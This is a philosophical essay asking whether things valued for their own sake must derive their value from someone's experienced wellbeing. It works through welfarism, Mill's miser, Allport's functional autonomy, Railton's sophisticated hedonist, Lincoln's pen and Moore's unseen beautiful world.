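# Must a value held for its own sake trace back to someone's experienced wellbeing?

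## The question and the possible answers

A rockfall has sealed a cave in a remote desert, and nobody will ever reach the painting inside, which is several thousand years old. A woman who once read a description of the painting simply hopes that it lasts. She knows that no news of it will reach her, so she will feel nothing whether it survives or crumbles.

The woman values the painting for its own sake, not merely as a means to something else. Philosophers call this valuing a thing finally. People value truth, wild nature, achievement and loyalty in the same way, and many do so even when nobody's experience is at stake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they are right to. Some think that such a value must trace back to somebody's experienced wellbeing. Where it seems not to, they conclude that something has interfered with the person's values, or that the person has misdescribed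 what she cares about. Others think the woman is making no mistake.

### Means, ends and how a life feels

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a series of questions to show why there must also be another kind of value. Helping people in need is good because it gives them what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. We can then ask what is good about their being pleased. If one thing derives its goodness from another, and that from a third, the series has to end with something that is good in itself.

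Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake. The moral philosopher William Frankena listed many more things that are good for their own sake, including life, knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. His entry for beauty refers to beauty "in objects contemplated", which, read strictly, excludes a painting in a sealed cave that no one sees.

*How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) shows that a person can value something for its own sake even when its importance derives from something else. Someone who cherishes her grandmother's ring does so because it was her grandmother's, so the ring's importance comes from her grandmother. Yet she does not treat it as a means of producing memories, as she might treat a digital photograph. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who writes on Kant, similarly argued that a beautifully enamelled frying pan may be good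 for its own sake partly because of the role it plays in our lives.

Tenen's own proposal is based on why a person responds to a thing as she does. To value sugar for the sake of a cake is to be disposed to want the sugar to contribute to the cake, and to treat that desire as a reason to buy or keep the sugar. A thing can contribute to something by helping to cause it or by being part of it. Someone who values a thing for its own sake may protect and admire it in the same ways, but not so that it will contribute to something further. The woman fits this description, which establishes what her attitude is but not whether the painting merits it.

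Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one living it. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, distinguishes what is good for a person from what is simply good. For example, if some people deserve to fare badly, making their lives worse for them may make the world better. Experienced wellbeing is wellbeing insofar as it depends on how life feels to the one living it. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain or displeasure is bad for us in itself, so on this view all wellbeing is experienced. Many non-hedonist philosophers think a life can also go well or badly in ways the person living it never feels.

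### Three senses of "trace back"

The claim that a value must trace back to experienced wellbeing can be about causes, justification, or what the person wants, and people easily confuse the three.

A value traces back to wellbeing in the causal sense if experiences of wellbeing produced it. Perhaps the woman cares about cave art because she spent happy afternoons as a child drawing bison with her grandfather. Causes of this sort matter in Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness*, which defends hedonism partly by examining where people's intuitions against it come from.

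In the justifying sense, wellbeing is what makes the thing worth caring about, even if the person isn't thinking about wellbeing. A hedonist can treat everything on Frankena's list this way. As Heathwood describes the position, knowledge and friendship are good because they make us happy, and they are worthless for the rare person who gets no pleasure from them.

In the object sense, wellbeing is what the person wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, discusses this claim in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He imagines a philosopher who insists that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing that he is well. Yudkowsky asks what the philosopher would make of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. To act, she had to imagine her son alive, which was a state of her mind, but her goal was a living son. The forum post *What are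 Emotions?* gives a gentler example. Its writer wants to make kinetic sculptures, denies wanting to do it in order to feel accomplished, and admits to not knowing the reason.

Answering the question in one sense does not settle it in the others. The afternoons with the grandfather may fully explain the woman's concern for the painting and still leave open whether the painting deserves any. Moving from the cause to a verdict requires a debunking argument, which claims that a belief or value loses support once we see what caused it. That argument needs a premise about which causes are discreditable, and happy afternoons are not obviously among them.

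Heathwood reports that Epicurus, Bentham and Mill all inferred that pleasure is our only good from the premise that pleasure is all we ever desire for its own sake. He points out that this inference seems to need a further premise, that whatever a person desires for its own sake is good for that person. This further premise is risky for a hedonist to rely on. Heathwood imagines someone with little interest in pleasure who wants, for its own sake, to climb all the tallest peaks in the world. If the premise is true, reaching the summits is good for her, and pleasure is not the only good.

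Wellbeing can also justify valuing something else for its own sake. Rawlette (2010) argues that, in the actual world, people may produce the most pleasure when they see other things as ends in themselves. A hedonist who agrees can accept everything the sculptor says about his motives and remain a hedonist.

### From welfarism to the dependence thesis

The dependence thesis is a claim about justification, namely that anything worth valuing for its own sake is worth valuing that way because of someone's experienced wellbeing. Two doctrines together imply it, or nearly do.

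One of them is welfarism, the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on the wellbeing of those in it. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, gives the core idea as the claim that a thing is good only if it is good for somebody. In the survey article *Welfarism*, Bramble distinguishes a pure form, on which nothing counts except how well off each individual is. Let a world be a complete history of the universe, and let u₁ to uₙ be the levels of wellbeing of the n individuals in it. Pure welfarism then makes the value of the world a function of those levels:

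V = V(u₁, …, uₙ)

A utilitarian who cares about total wellbeing adds the levels up, but V need not be a sum. It could give extra weight to the worst off.

The other doctrine is the experience requirement, the claim that two lives can differ in wellbeing only if they differ in experience. Write eᵢ for everything that person i experiences over a lifetime. The requirement makes each person's wellbeing a function of that person's experience:

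uᵢ = f(eᵢ)

Substituting the second formula into the first gives the value of the world as V(f(e₁), …, f(eₙ)), which depends only on experiences. If the painting lasts in one world and crumbles in another, but the same people have the same experiences in both, then every eᵢ is the same, and so is every uᵢ. V is therefore the same in both worlds, so the painting's survival adds nothing to it.

The formulas fall a little short of the dependence thesis. They concern the value of worlds, while the thesis concerns what is worth valuing, so the argument also needs the premise that a thing is worth valuing for its own sake only if it can make some world better. Someone might deny this premise because she thinks it right to cherish her grandmother's ring but doesn't think the ring makes the universe better. The thesis is also that experience is what makes things good, and the derivation shows only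 that value never changes unless experience changes. Welfarists have an answer to this second point, since the explanatory claim is much of what draws people to their view. Most things that seem plainly good, such as health, prosperity and the end of a conflict, seem good chiefly because they make lives better, and Bramble reports that many people also feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. He also cites the philosopher Simon Keller, who thinks non-welfarists should hesitate when their view implies that we should make people worse off to uphold a value that is of no good to anyone. Spending a village's water money on shoring up the cave would be an example.

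### Where a critic can refuse

Someone who wants to keep the painting's value has to reject welfarism or the experience requirement, and it matters a good deal which.

People who reject welfarism think that something besides wellbeing makes the world better. The online textbook chapter *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* considers environmental value, aesthetic value and distributive justice as candidates. Bramble relates an argument by the philosopher Susan Wolf, who points out that great art is abundant. If the excellent novel you enjoyed last year had not existed, you would have read another just as good, so perhaps no single work leaves its audience better off on balance. Wolf says the works are still valuable. Bramble replies that a work can be valuable without bringing a net benefit, and that without Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* many of us would be worse off in one respect. This reply is fair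 for *Sunflowers*, which people go and look at, but it doesn't apply to the cave painting.

Impure welfarists take a middle position. They let V depend on facts connected with wellbeing other than its level, such as whether people deserve what they get. W. D. Ross asked his readers to compare two universes with the same totals of virtue and vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. He expected few people to hesitate to call the first better. If Ross is right, the derivation fails, because two worlds could match in everyone's experience and still differ in value. For example, a man might sincerely remember being a hero in both worlds but have actually been one, and so deserve a hero's happiness, in only the first. But the existence of a painting nobody contemplates is not a fact about what anyone deserves, so this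 position does little to help someone who thinks such a painting has value.

Those who reject the experience requirement still hold that only wellbeing counts, but deny that wellbeing consists entirely of experience. Welfarism permits this because, according to *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism*, it doesn't specify which things are good, only that they must be good for beings. Defenders of the requirement sometimes picture each of us behind a "veil of experience", so that events that never get through it have no effect on our lives. The blog post *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) objects that this confuses two meanings of "affect", since an event can leave everything about you unchanged and still give you self-interested reasons to care about it. Philosophers mostly test the requirement on cases of deception that the victim never discovers.

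The main rival that drops the requirement is preferentism, which holds that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. On this view, the woman is better off if the painting survives. Heathwood raises a standard difficulty. You would presumably prefer that a stranger you will never know about not suffer from migraines, but it is hard to believe that your own life goes better if he doesn't. Hoping that a painting in a sealed cave survives looks rather similar. Even if preferentism is true, the value it gives the painting depends on someone wanting it to last. Someone who thinks the painting matters even if no one cares about it must give up welfarism as well.

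### Two diagnoses and a third possibility

Anyone who accepts the dependence thesis must still explain why the woman seems to care about the painting and not about how anyone feels.

The instrumental diagnosis is that a value which seems independent of experience is justified only by the wellbeing it serves. The forum post *Rock bottom terminal value* defends a bold version. It works through the top of Frankena's list and concludes that even life and consciousness are instrumental, since nobody would want them if existence were only pain and misery. But a thing can be worth having only under some condition without being a means to that condition, as the grandmother's ring shows. A more careful version would borrow from Rawlette and say that people who sincerely care about old paintings get more out of art than people who keep asking how they will benefit. The woman's attitude would then be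 justified by what it does for her life as a whole, though this particular painting never benefits anyone. This version justifies her caring about the painting, but it does not show that the painting itself is valuable.

The corruption diagnosis is that a person holds the value only because an outside process altered her values in a way that discredits it. The philosopher Roger Crisp makes an argument of this form, which Guy Fletcher reconstructs in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007). Our hunter-gatherer ancestors who brought back more food would have received a larger share, along with esteem and status. That would explain why we tend to prize accomplishment, and Crisp thinks it casts some doubt on whether accomplishment has any value apart from pleasure.

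The third possibility is that the value is justified in its own right. The painting is old and beautiful and somebody made it with care, and these facts are reason enough to want it to last.

The corruption diagnosis concerns how a value arose, and the instrumental diagnosis concerns what supports it, so they can both be true of the same value. Suppose a hypnotist implanted the woman's concern without asking her, and it has since filled her evenings with pleasant reading. Both diagnoses might well hold. Both might also fail, but that would not establish the third possibility, because a value with an innocent history and no benefit to wellbeing could still be a whim that no reason supports. A bad history also does not prove that the painting is unimportant, since a hypnotist can implant a concern for something that deserves it.

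The strength of the corruption diagnosis depends on what "corrupted" means. On one reading, a value is corrupted if the process that produced it ignores the person's reasons. Hypnosis is such a process, since it could have produced a concern with bottle tops just as well. But infants also come to love their parents and dislike pain without being reasoned into it, and a hedonist can't use a charge that applies to the dislike of pain. This reading needs a further condition to separate processes that discredit a value from those that merely come before reasoning starts.

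On another reading, a value is corrupted if the person would disown it once informed, including about how she acquired it. The two readings can give different results. The hypnotist's subject may learn the whole story, think it over and be glad that she cares about cave art. Her value is then corrupted on the first reading, because the process that produced it did not respond to her reasons, but not on the second, because she does not disown it. The reverse is true of a man who devotes himself to a guru after weighing what he took to be good evidence of the guru's wisdom. He responded to reasons throughout, but he will drop the devotion when he learns that the evidence was fake.

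The disowning test shares a weakness that Heathwood finds in the version of preferentism that counts only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Someone's idealised self, with enormous powers of appreciation, might want caviar and experimental music that the actual person hates, so it is not clear why that self's judgment should bind her. He also suspects that people who describe the idealised self decide beforehand which desires are respectable and then attribute those to it. A critic who is already sure that uncontemplated paintings do not matter will expect an informed woman to stop caring about hers, while an admirer of cave art will expect her to care more.

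## Money and virtue: how a means becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described an ordinary process by which people who first want something for what it brings come to want it for itself. His main examples were money and virtue. Mill was a hedonist who held that only happiness is worth wanting for itself, so he also had to explain how anyone could want money or virtue in that way.

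### Mill's argument

Mill holds that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. People desire happiness, so happiness is desirable. To show that nothing else is desirable as an end, he has to show that people desire nothing else as an end, and he admits that they seem to. For example, they desire virtue, which people ordinarily distinguish from happiness.

Mill starts with money, which he says is originally no more desirable than shiny pebbles and is wanted only for what it buys. But money goes together with so many satisfactions that the thought of having it becomes pleasant, and some people end up wanting to possess it more than they want to spend it. Their desire for money can keep growing even as their desires for the things it buys fade. People come to want power and fame for their own sake in the same way, though Mill allows that these seem to carry a little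 pleasure of their own from the start.

Virtue begins as a means too. People first care about it because it leads to pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain. A child might tell the truth to avoid a scolding, and thirty years later feel bad about a lie that nobody could discover.

Mill thinks life would offer few sources of happiness if things that start as means could not become pleasures in their own right, so he does not regard this change as a malfunction. He even says that a mind is not in the right state unless it loves virtue for its own sake, including when a virtuous act brings none of the usual benefits.

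To fit this into hedonism, he says that a thing someone wants for itself has become part of that person's happiness. We do not listen to music in order to add to a separate stock of happiness, since enjoying the music is some of the happiness. Virtue and money can come to work in the same way. The argument then runs:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Whatever people desire, they desire either as a means to happiness or as part of it.
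3. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

### Does "happiness" change its meaning?

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacks the second step. Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asks whether Mill really believes that the coins themselves are part of somebody's pleasant feelings. He accuses Mill of treating a mere means as part of the end, and so of destroying the distinction between means and ends on which hedonism depends.

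"Happiness" seems to have two meanings in the argument. If it means all the things a person wants for their own sake, the second step is true of everyone, including a woman who wants a painting to last in a cave that nobody will ever enter. But then the conclusion is only that the things people want for their own sake are desirable, which a hedonist's opponents can accept. If "happiness" means pleasure and the absence of pain, the conclusion is hedonism, but the second step is then true only if coins are feelings, which they are not.

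Some of Mill's other remarks could help repair the argument. He also calls these acquired ends "sources of pleasure", and he says that people who want virtue for its own sake do so because being conscious of having it is a pleasure, or being conscious of lacking it is a pain. On this reading, the pleasure the miser gets from thinking about his hoard is part of his happiness, and the hoard is only its cause. This is probably what Mill meant, and it isn't absurd. But it doesn't establish the second step, because the miser wants the gold itself. If a servant swapped the gold for painted lead and the miser never noticed, he would still have the pleasure without the gold he wanted.

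Mill also defends his view by claiming that desiring a thing and finding the thought of it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. He says we can confirm this by carefully observing ourselves and other people. But he also says it is metaphysically impossible to desire something except in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is, which is odd, because a claim like that should not depend on observation. Even if he is right, and the thought of gold pleases the miser whenever he wants gold, it doesn't follow that he is after the pleasure. The mother in Yudkowsky's example presumably liked the thought of her son being alive, but she was trying to save him.

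Mill knew that people of settled character often keep pursuing a purpose after they have stopped enjoying it. He attributes this to the will, which grows out of desire and later runs on habit. This protects his theory but makes it very hard to test, because whenever someone pursues a thing without expecting pleasure from it, Mill can say that the person wills it but does not desire it.

The argument therefore fails to prove that happiness is the only thing people want for its own sake. A hedonist can give up the proof and still keep Mill's account of how people come to want things like money and virtue for their own sake.

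### The miser and the honest woman

On Mill's account, a miser and a woman who would not cheat even if she were certain to get away with it acquired their values in the same way. Each began by wanting something as a means, came to associate it with pleasure or relief from pain, and now wants it for itself.

Mill judges the love of money and the love of virtue differently because of their effects on other people. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to those around him, whereas nothing makes him as great a blessing to them as a disinterested love of virtue. Mill therefore tolerates the love of money, power or fame up to the point where it does more harm than good, and wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as they can. By this standard, wanting money for its own sake is not wrong in itself, and a miser who enjoys counting his coins would be acceptable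 if he paid his debts and neglected nobody.

If the process that turns a means into an end discredited the values it produced, it would discredit the woman's honesty as well as the miser's avarice. In both cases, the process does not respond to reasons. The miser would have come to love pebbles if shops had accepted them, and a child whose family rewarded cruelty might have come to love cruelty. Anyone who calls avarice corrupt and honesty sound needs a reason other than how the two values arose.

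Money is worth what it will buy, and the miser has stopped buying things, so one suggestion is that he has forgotten what money is for. Similarly, the honest woman keeps telling the truth even when it does nobody any good, and Mill wants her to. He thinks that feelings of pleasure and pain are too unreliable to keep a person honest every time, and that other people need to be able to count on her. Yet carrying on past the point of usefulness is a fault in the miser and a merit in her. For Mill, the difference is how each habit affects people's happiness over the long run. A non-hedonist could say instead that honesty deserves to be valued for itself and coins do not. How the two people came by their values doesn't support one explanation over the other.

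### Motives that outlive their causes

Seventy-four years after Mill, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives regularly outlive the needs that gave rise to them. His opponents traced every motive back to a few inborn drives. The psychologist William McDougall, for instance, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult purposes have a history reaching back to infancy, but he denied that the original needs still drive them. He compared these purposes to a tree, which grows from a seed but does not keep drawing nourishment from it.

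Functional autonomy is a present motive's independence from the need it grew out of. Allport's examples include a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a musician who began practicing seriously because a rebuke stung him, and who now loves his instrument more than anything. A third is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even if careful work costs him money and nobody praises it.

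The fullest example is a mother who did not want her child. She looked after him because she feared the neighbours and the law, and perhaps because she hoped he would support her in old age. She came to love him through looking after him. He is now a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Her original reasons for looking after him have disappeared or now count against doing so.

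Allport adds some laboratory evidence, such as rats that learned a habit when hungry and often kept it up when full.

The examples are strong evidence against the view that the old need still secretly motivates these people. They are weaker evidence against Mill, because the sailor and the musician may get a great deal of pleasure from the sea and from music. Mill would expect this, since his theory is that association turns means into sources of pleasure. The mother's case is harder for him to explain, though he could point to the pain she would feel if she abandoned her son.

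The main objection to functional autonomy came from McDougall, who asked why, if habits can turn into motives, the habits we practise most don't become our strongest motives. People who have got dressed every morning for forty years don't start doing it for its own sake. Allport thought the objection required an amendment, and replied that a skill motivates us only while we are still acquiring it. A new driver is eager to drive, but loses that eagerness once driving becomes automatic. Science, art and love can motivate a person for life because nobody ever completes them.

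This principle fits the musician better than the workman, who may have mastered his trade decades ago, and it is unclear what is unfinished about the sailor's longing for the sea. Allport also concedes in a footnote that some people seem to like walking or talking for its own sake. With these exceptions, the principle plausibly describes a motive that has become independent, but it is not much use for predicting which habits will become independent.

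Allport applies the same principle to phobias, stammers and compulsions, which often persist after treatment has uncovered their origins. Functional autonomy thus covers both Louis Pasteur's devotion to research and a man's lifelong fear after a car crash. The frightened man would be delighted to lose his fear, but Pasteur presumably would not have wanted to lose his devotion. A motive can be independent of its origins without being one of the person's values, and the person's attitude to the motive is better evidence of whether they value it than its independence is.

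### The paradox of hedonism

Mill wanted people to love virtue for itself because people who do so make the world happier. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) examines whether a hedonist can take the same approach to his own life. He begins with the paradox of hedonism. Making your own happiness your only ultimate aim is not contradictory, but it tends to be self-defeating, because you may miss the friendships and commitments that make people happiest. The hedonist finds that people who care less about happiness than he does have more of it.

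Railton's solution is to distinguish thinking like a hedonist from living as hedonism recommends. Subjective hedonism is the view that a person should, whenever possible, work out which act would add most to his happiness and do it. Objective hedonism is the view that he should do what would in fact add most to his happiness, even if this means not thinking about happiness. A sophisticated hedonist aims to lead the happiest life he can, so he stops reasoning like a hedonist when that gets in the way.

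Railton explains how this might work with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about the result. He works at this until he loves playing for its own sake, and he starts to win. He would have dropped the plan if his results had got worse. He isn't deceiving himself, because he can remember that he wants to win and still be absorbed in the game.

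A hedonist can approach friendship in the same way. He notices that the happiest people are loyal friends and that merely seeming loyal doesn't have the same effect, so he sets out to become loyal. If he succeeds, he will often act for a friend's sake without thinking about what he gets out of it. Railton adds the condition that the sophisticated hedonist would not act as he does if doing so were incompatible with leading the happiest life available to him.

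Suppose such a man visits a friend in hospital. He goes because she is ill and lonely, so his concern for her is not instrumental. According to hedonism, being the sort of man who goes is justified because such people lead happier lives. An attitude can therefore be non-instrumental even though its justification is instrumental, and the more careful version of the instrumental diagnosis depends on this.

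But anyone who offers that diagnosis has to show that holding the value increases wellbeing. This is easy to believe of friendship, but Allport mentions a businessman, rich for many years, who ruins his health and sometimes his fortune to carry on his plans. If the man's devotion makes his life worse and benefits nobody else, a hedonist cannot justify it by appeal to wellbeing and has to say that the man should care less about his plans.

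Railton is not a hedonist himself. He thinks other things besides happiness are good in themselves, including knowledge, beauty and solidarity. He uses the hedonist as a simpler model for the consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they produce.

### Love with a condition attached

A person might well be hurt to learn that her friend was a sophisticated hedonist. He visits her because he cares about her, but he would eventually stop if the friendship no longer fit the happiest life he could have. A natural objection is that a commitment held on that condition is not full love.

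Railton answers that very few people would have genuine commitments if these had to be unconditional. A man may love both his wife and his child for their own sake, even though he cannot put both first when their needs conflict. Friendships also fade when someone moves to another country. Valuing a friend for her own sake partly means treating her needs as reasons to act that do not depend on any further concern, but those reasons need not outweigh all others. Railton adds that a sensible hedonist would not keep checking whether each friendship was still worth keeping, since constant checking would destroy the attachments that make people happiest.

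This deals well with the complaint that the hedonist's love is too weak, but what his love is conditional on can also matter. Imagine a husband who never thinks about his wife's fortune and always acts out of affection, but who would leave her if she lost the money. His motives on any given day are fine, but most wives would still feel cheated. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, raise a similar difficulty for the consequentialist version of Railton's view. They argue that the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so acting from better motives does not remove the problem. The same argument seems to apply to the hedonist, perhaps with more force, since his condition is his own happiness.

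Railton partly concedes this, saying in a note that it probably does matter what a commitment is contingent on. He leaves open whether the happiest lives include commitments contingent on one's own happiness. He also observes that close friends often develop a sense of duty that outlasts their affection. If the most satisfying friendships normally include such a sense of duty, someone who cares ultimately about his own happiness has a problem whenever duty and happiness conflict.

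Railton even allows that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of other values. A hedonist who discovered this would have a hedonistic reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton says hedonism could still be the correct standard for judging the hedonist's life, because he would have changed his beliefs to meet that standard.

The critic may therefore be right about love without having refuted hedonism. Perhaps full love must be unconditional, and a hedonist can recommend becoming someone who loves that way. But if hedonism judges a man's life by his own happiness, it has the uncomfortable consequence that his unconditional loyalty to a friend was a mistake if it made his life less happy on the whole. His feelings towards his friend would not reveal the mistake, so a person cannot refute the instrumental diagnosis just by reporting that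 he sincerely cares.

Utilitarians, who count everyone's wellbeing, have another way to make room for friendship. The online textbook chapter *The Alienation Objection* describes a "subsumption" strategy, on which a utilitarian's motivation already includes direct concern for particular people. Caring about everyone's good includes caring about this friend. The strategy suits friends because they have wellbeing, but a utilitarian who wants to approve of the woman's concern for a painting, which has none, will probably need something like Railton's indirect justification.

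### Lincoln's pen

Mill assumed that anything worth wanting must be either a means to happiness or part of it, so he had to count money and virtue as parts of happiness. Korsgaard (1983) offers another option in *Two distinctions in goodness*. She separates the contrast between final and instrumental value from the contrast between intrinsic value, which lies in the thing itself, and extrinsic value, which comes from outside it. People who confuse the two contrasts will think that anything good only because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. If we keep them separate, virtue could be good for its own sake on the condition that people take pleasure in it, even though it is neither a means to pleasure nor a feeling.

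Korsgaard thinks a thing can be valued for its own sake on the condition that it is useful. People who want a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka that would keep them warmer, so they don't value the coat only as protection from the cold. But if human beings never felt cold, nobody would have thought of coats. Tenen mentions a cyclist who admires her racing bike for its sleek design, which also makes it fast.

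Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that a thing's past usefulness can have the same effect. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Its value now doesn't come from its usefulness as a tool, since it has already served its purpose, or from its materials, since an identical pen from the same maker would lack that value. Kagan suggests that we may reasonably value Lincoln's pen for its own sake because of its history, and that destroying it would make the world slightly poorer.

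Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the example cannot show this. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, it is because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. So the pen's value derives from the value of something else, which value for a thing's own sake is not supposed to do. Tucker thinks the pen has sentimental value instead.

Tucker is surely right that the pen's value comes from something else. A pen used to sign a deportation order would not be a treasure. But whether such derived value can also be final depends on how we define final value. A museum visitor can value Lincoln's pen for its own sake, in Tenen's sense, while knowing exactly where its importance comes from. So the disagreement is partly about what to call such value. Whatever we call it, the visitor does not want the pen as a means to the thing that makes it important.

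The pen also shows that someone could accept the dependence thesis and still reject welfarism. If emancipation was good only because of how the lives of the people it freed felt to them, the pen would be worth valuing because of somebody's experienced wellbeing, as the dependence thesis requires. But if the pen were locked in a vault that nobody would ever open, everyone could have exactly the same experiences whether it lasted or crumbled. If Kagan is right, the world in which it lasted would still be better, although nobody in it would be better off.

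This gives only limited help to the woman who hopes the cave painting will last. She could say that the painting gets its importance from the pleasure its maker took in painting it. But she admires it for being old, beautiful and carefully made, and it would be all of those things even if the painter had been miserable throughout.

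## A beautiful world nobody sees, and the last person on Earth

The woman who hopes the cave painting will last thinks beauty has value even if nobody will ever enjoy it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick claimed in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He admitted that people call lifeless things good because they are beautiful, and that an artist may work without a thought for his audience. But he held that beautiful things are worth producing only because somebody might contemplate them. He added that when people call beauty objective, they mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from minds.

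### Moore's two worlds

G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism* that he, for one, did consider it rational to aim at producing beauty that nobody could ever see. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains whatever the reader most admires on earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, all in perfect proportion. The other is the ugliest world the reader can imagine, a heap of filth. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist. If we could produce either world and nothing better, he thinks we would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

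Sidgwick's claim is universal, so a single exception refutes it, and Moore can concede a great deal. He grants that nobody will ever face such a choice, that in practice some effect on conscious beings should always come before mere beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But he excludes only human beings, and a world with seas and forests might contain other animals. Sidgwick allows that things can be good in relation to any consciousness, so the reader has to exclude conscious animals too.

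In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore sets out the general method. To find out whether a thing is good in itself, we imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. To compare the value of two things, we imagine each alone. Moore thinks this isolation test protects us from two mistakes.

Something we cannot do without is not necessarily good in itself, and Moore believes that people overlook this about freedom. Perhaps nothing very good can exist without freedom, but he thinks it has no value of its own.

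The other mistake is to think that if one part of a good whole is worthless alone, all the value must lie in the rest. Moore rejects this inference with his principle of organic unities, which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that enjoying a symphony is good, and that hearing it without pleasure would be worthless. A hedonist might conclude that only the pleasure was valuable. Moore replies that the same amount of pleasure by itself may be worth far less than the enjoyment of the symphony.

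The principle weakens Moore's own argument. He infers from the two worlds that a beautiful thing's mere existence adds to a world's goodness, however many people are there to enjoy it. But if the value of a whole isn't simply the sum of the values of its parts, a thing that is good alone might add nothing when other things are present. So even if the comparison of the two worlds refutes Sidgwick, it may show little about the value of a painting in a world full of people.

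### Moore changes his mind

By the end of *Principia Ethica*, Moore had already weakened his claim about unseen beauty considerably. In *The Ideal*, he still thinks that unseen beauty has some value, but calls it "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He says the best things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

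In *The Last Man*, Lamb (2018) traces Moore's retreat further. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He thought the feeling might always have to include some pleasure. In 1942 he told his critics that no state of affairs can be good unless its existence entails that somebody is having an experience. On this view, the beautiful world that nobody sees, which he had earlier considered slightly good, is not good at all.

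The isolation test relies only on our considered judgment of the isolated thing, and Moore, who invented the test, reached opposite judgments within nine years. His change of mind doesn't prove that his second answer was right, but it should make anyone who relies on his first answer less confident of it.

A critic of hedonism can still accept the second answer, however. Even if every good thing must contain consciousness, something other than how it feels could make it good. In *The Ideal*, Moore imagines a person who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, none of which is real. He judges that a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the people existed, partly merely because the person's beliefs would be false. Someone could agree with him and also think that beauty is worthless where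 there are no minds. That person would see no value in the sealed painting but would still reject the dependence thesis.

### Sidgwick on knowledge, beauty and virtue

Sidgwick's larger argument covers knowledge, virtue and freedom as well as beauty. He does not deny that people want these things for their own sake. A man may prefer the truth to a comforting fiction even though he expects the truth to hurt more. Sidgwick says this man is choosing a certain relation between his mind and the world, not a state of consciousness. If he later found out that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly. He would have no reason to think so if he had only been choosing between two feelings.

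Sidgwick therefore accepts that people can desire things other than experiences. But he claims that when we sit down "in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we give to knowledge or beauty only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. He based this claim on his own reflection, and Moore reached a different conclusion by the same method in 1903.

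Sidgwick also argues, relying less on introspection, that common sense praises these goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He doubts that anyone would still admire a form of government if they were certain it did nothing for the general happiness. People admire scientific knowledge most when it has proved useful. They also respect research that seems useless, but he can explain this by the facts that such research has often turned out to be useful, that curiosity is an innocent pleasure, and that the habit of inquiry tends to lead to useful discoveries. Where even these benefits are lacking, people start to complain about wasted effort. When they dispute whether some kind of research is legitimate, as they did over vivisection in his day, both sides argue about how much good and harm it does.

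Virtue is a harder case for Sidgwick, because people rarely ask whether anyone could have too much of it. He points to moral fanatics, who cultivate virtue so intensely that they neglect everything else that makes people happy. He expects us to agree that in such cases we should judge how far to cultivate virtue by its effect on happiness.

Sidgwick has to explain why so many people refuse to accept happiness as the only ultimate end. He says the word "pleasure" makes them think of its coarser kinds, and "happiness" suggests a person pursuing his own at other people's expense. People are also happier when they care about things other than happiness. Sidgwick therefore wants us to pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes, much as Railton's sophisticated hedonist pursues friendship, and to decide how much attention each deserves by its effect on happiness.

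Trivial knowledge seems to support Sidgwick. If a man counts all the pebbles on a beach, few people will think his total worth much, even if it is accurate and was hard to obtain. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself can explain this too, by saying that knowledge is better the more it helps us understand, and a pebble count helps us understand almost nothing. To separate the two explanations, we have to hold usefulness and enjoyment constant. Suppose an astronomer works out how a distant galaxy formed. She and the pebble counter enjoy themselves equally, work alone, and die the next day without telling anyone what they found. If her discovery still seems the better thing to have known, the difference cannot come from pleasure or usefulness. Sidgwick could say that we admire her out of habit, because research like hers is usually more fruitful. That may be true, but his evidence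 was that praise and happiness go together, and he would now be explaining away an exception.

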